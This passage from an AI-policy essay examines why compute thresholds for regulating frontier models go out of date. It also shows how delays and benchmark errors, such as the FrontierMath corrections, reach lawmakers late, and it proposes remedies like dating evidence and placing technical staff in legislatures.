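There were also practical reasons. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes computation as quantifiable, detectable and excludable (a government can deny someone the chips), and says few companies make the hardware. It compares controlling computation to controlling uranium enrichment. But it also notes that companies may not disclose, or even track, exactly how much computation they use.

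No scientific finding makes 10^25 or 10^26 operations a natural threshold. In mid-2024 the most advanced models had used about 10^25 operations in training, so they were already at the European threshold, and the American one was about ten times higher. Training computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes 17 months. Bengio and colleagues report that the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 by 2025. Models therefore reached a threshold meant for the next generation in about the time the imaginary FrontierMath bill needed to become law.

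More efficient training causes the opposite problem, because it lets capable models slip under the line. If developers need *e* times less computation each year for the same performance, the time until a model needs only a tenth as much is:

years = log 10 / log *e*

Estimates of *e* range from 2, which gives a wait of 3.3 years, to 6, which gives 1.3 years. A middle value of 3 gives 2.1 years. This has probably affected real models already. OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. A threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the stronger GPT-5.

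Newer models can also do more of their work after training. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they have more computing power for this. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that neither the European nor the American threshold counts computation during use. In his hypothetical example, a capability that would normally need 10^26 operations in training might need only 10^24 if the model makes up the difference during use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that many techniques for using extra computation stop helping beyond some point, but says companies will probably raise that limit.

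Training computation has become a less reliable proxy for capability, but a model trained with 10^26 operations is still much more likely to be powerful than one trained with 10^22. Bengio and colleagues found that more computation in initial training was still improving models, so Ansari goes too far when he calls the idea that training computation determines capability "empirically false at the frontier".

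### The case for a crude first filter

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. On this view, a threshold only has to spare the great majority of developers from testing for catastrophic risks, and a closer look at the remaining models can then find the dangerous ones. Ansari also accepts this use.

This defence works if something useful happens after the filter. The AI Act meets this condition, because a model above the threshold must undergo evaluation, and the evaluators can give it plenty of computation to reason with. But a model below the threshold may never be examined closely. A first filter should therefore err towards catching too many models, especially if a harmless model only has to go through one extra round of tests.

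*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* proposes a second threshold, for example 10^24 operations, for models that developers have trained further to benefit from long reasoning. This would cover some models that the main threshold misses, but it would also replace a simple count of operations with an argument about which kinds of training qualify.

### When waiting removes errors

People who read research late sometimes avoid repeating its mistakes. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released a month later, dealt with errors in 42% of them. Anyone who had quoted a FrontierMath score before then had relied on a faulty test. In February 2026 OpenAI reported similar trouble with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where many of the problems it had audited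 had tests that rejected correct solutions. Bengio and colleagues had used the same benchmark that month to chart progress.

Haste also causes errors. Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 in the month of its release and, because the result was urgent, counted questions as wrong if the connection failed. This happened with 8 of the 48 Tier 4 questions. The published score was 2%, or one correct answer. Grok 4 would have scored 19% if it had solved all eight, though that is unlikely.

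Delay helps only if someone uses the time to check the results. The safety report came out six months after GPT-5 but four months before Epoch AI corrected the benchmark, so its readers got an old, uncorrected score. The correction did not undermine the main finding that models were getting better at mathematics very quickly. An official can reasonably wait for confirmation before writing an exact score into a rule, but should need less of it before preparing for rapid change.

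### Ways to shorten the delay

The easiest remedy is to print the cut-off date for evidence wherever people will read the findings. Bengio and colleagues give theirs in the introduction, but not in the one-page list of key developments or the three-page executive summary, the parts busy officials are most likely to read. If the claim about half-hour tasks had a note beside it such as "Evidence up to November 2025", an aide reading it in September would know to look for a newer figure.

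Interim updates shorten the synthesis stage. The safety report's team published two in autumn 2025, and with another in summer 2026, the aide could have learned that FrontierMath scores had risen and that the problems needed correcting. But frequent updates leave less time for review, and readers may not know which version is the latest. Updates work best for numbers that change quickly, while the explanation of how training works can stay in the yearly report.

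Adjustable definitions deal with the later stages. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, which is quicker than passing a new law. Companies would have less certainty about their future duties, and the agency would need data that developers may not keep. It would also need a forecast, and the available ones differ widely. In the same chapter, Bengio and colleagues write that the computation used for the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, or about 3,000-fold if the current trend continued. At fivefold growth per year, the first increase would take three years and the second would take five.

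Technical staff inside a legislature or ministry could help at every stage, because they can read a study when it appears and notice when a draft relies on an old one. Of these remedies, only this one would also help with the misunderstandings García Martínez met. But technical staff cost more than putting a date on a page, and when they leave, they take their knowledge with them. A legislature that can't afford a specialist for each office could put a few in its research service and have them check every AI bill for outdated numbers before the final vote.
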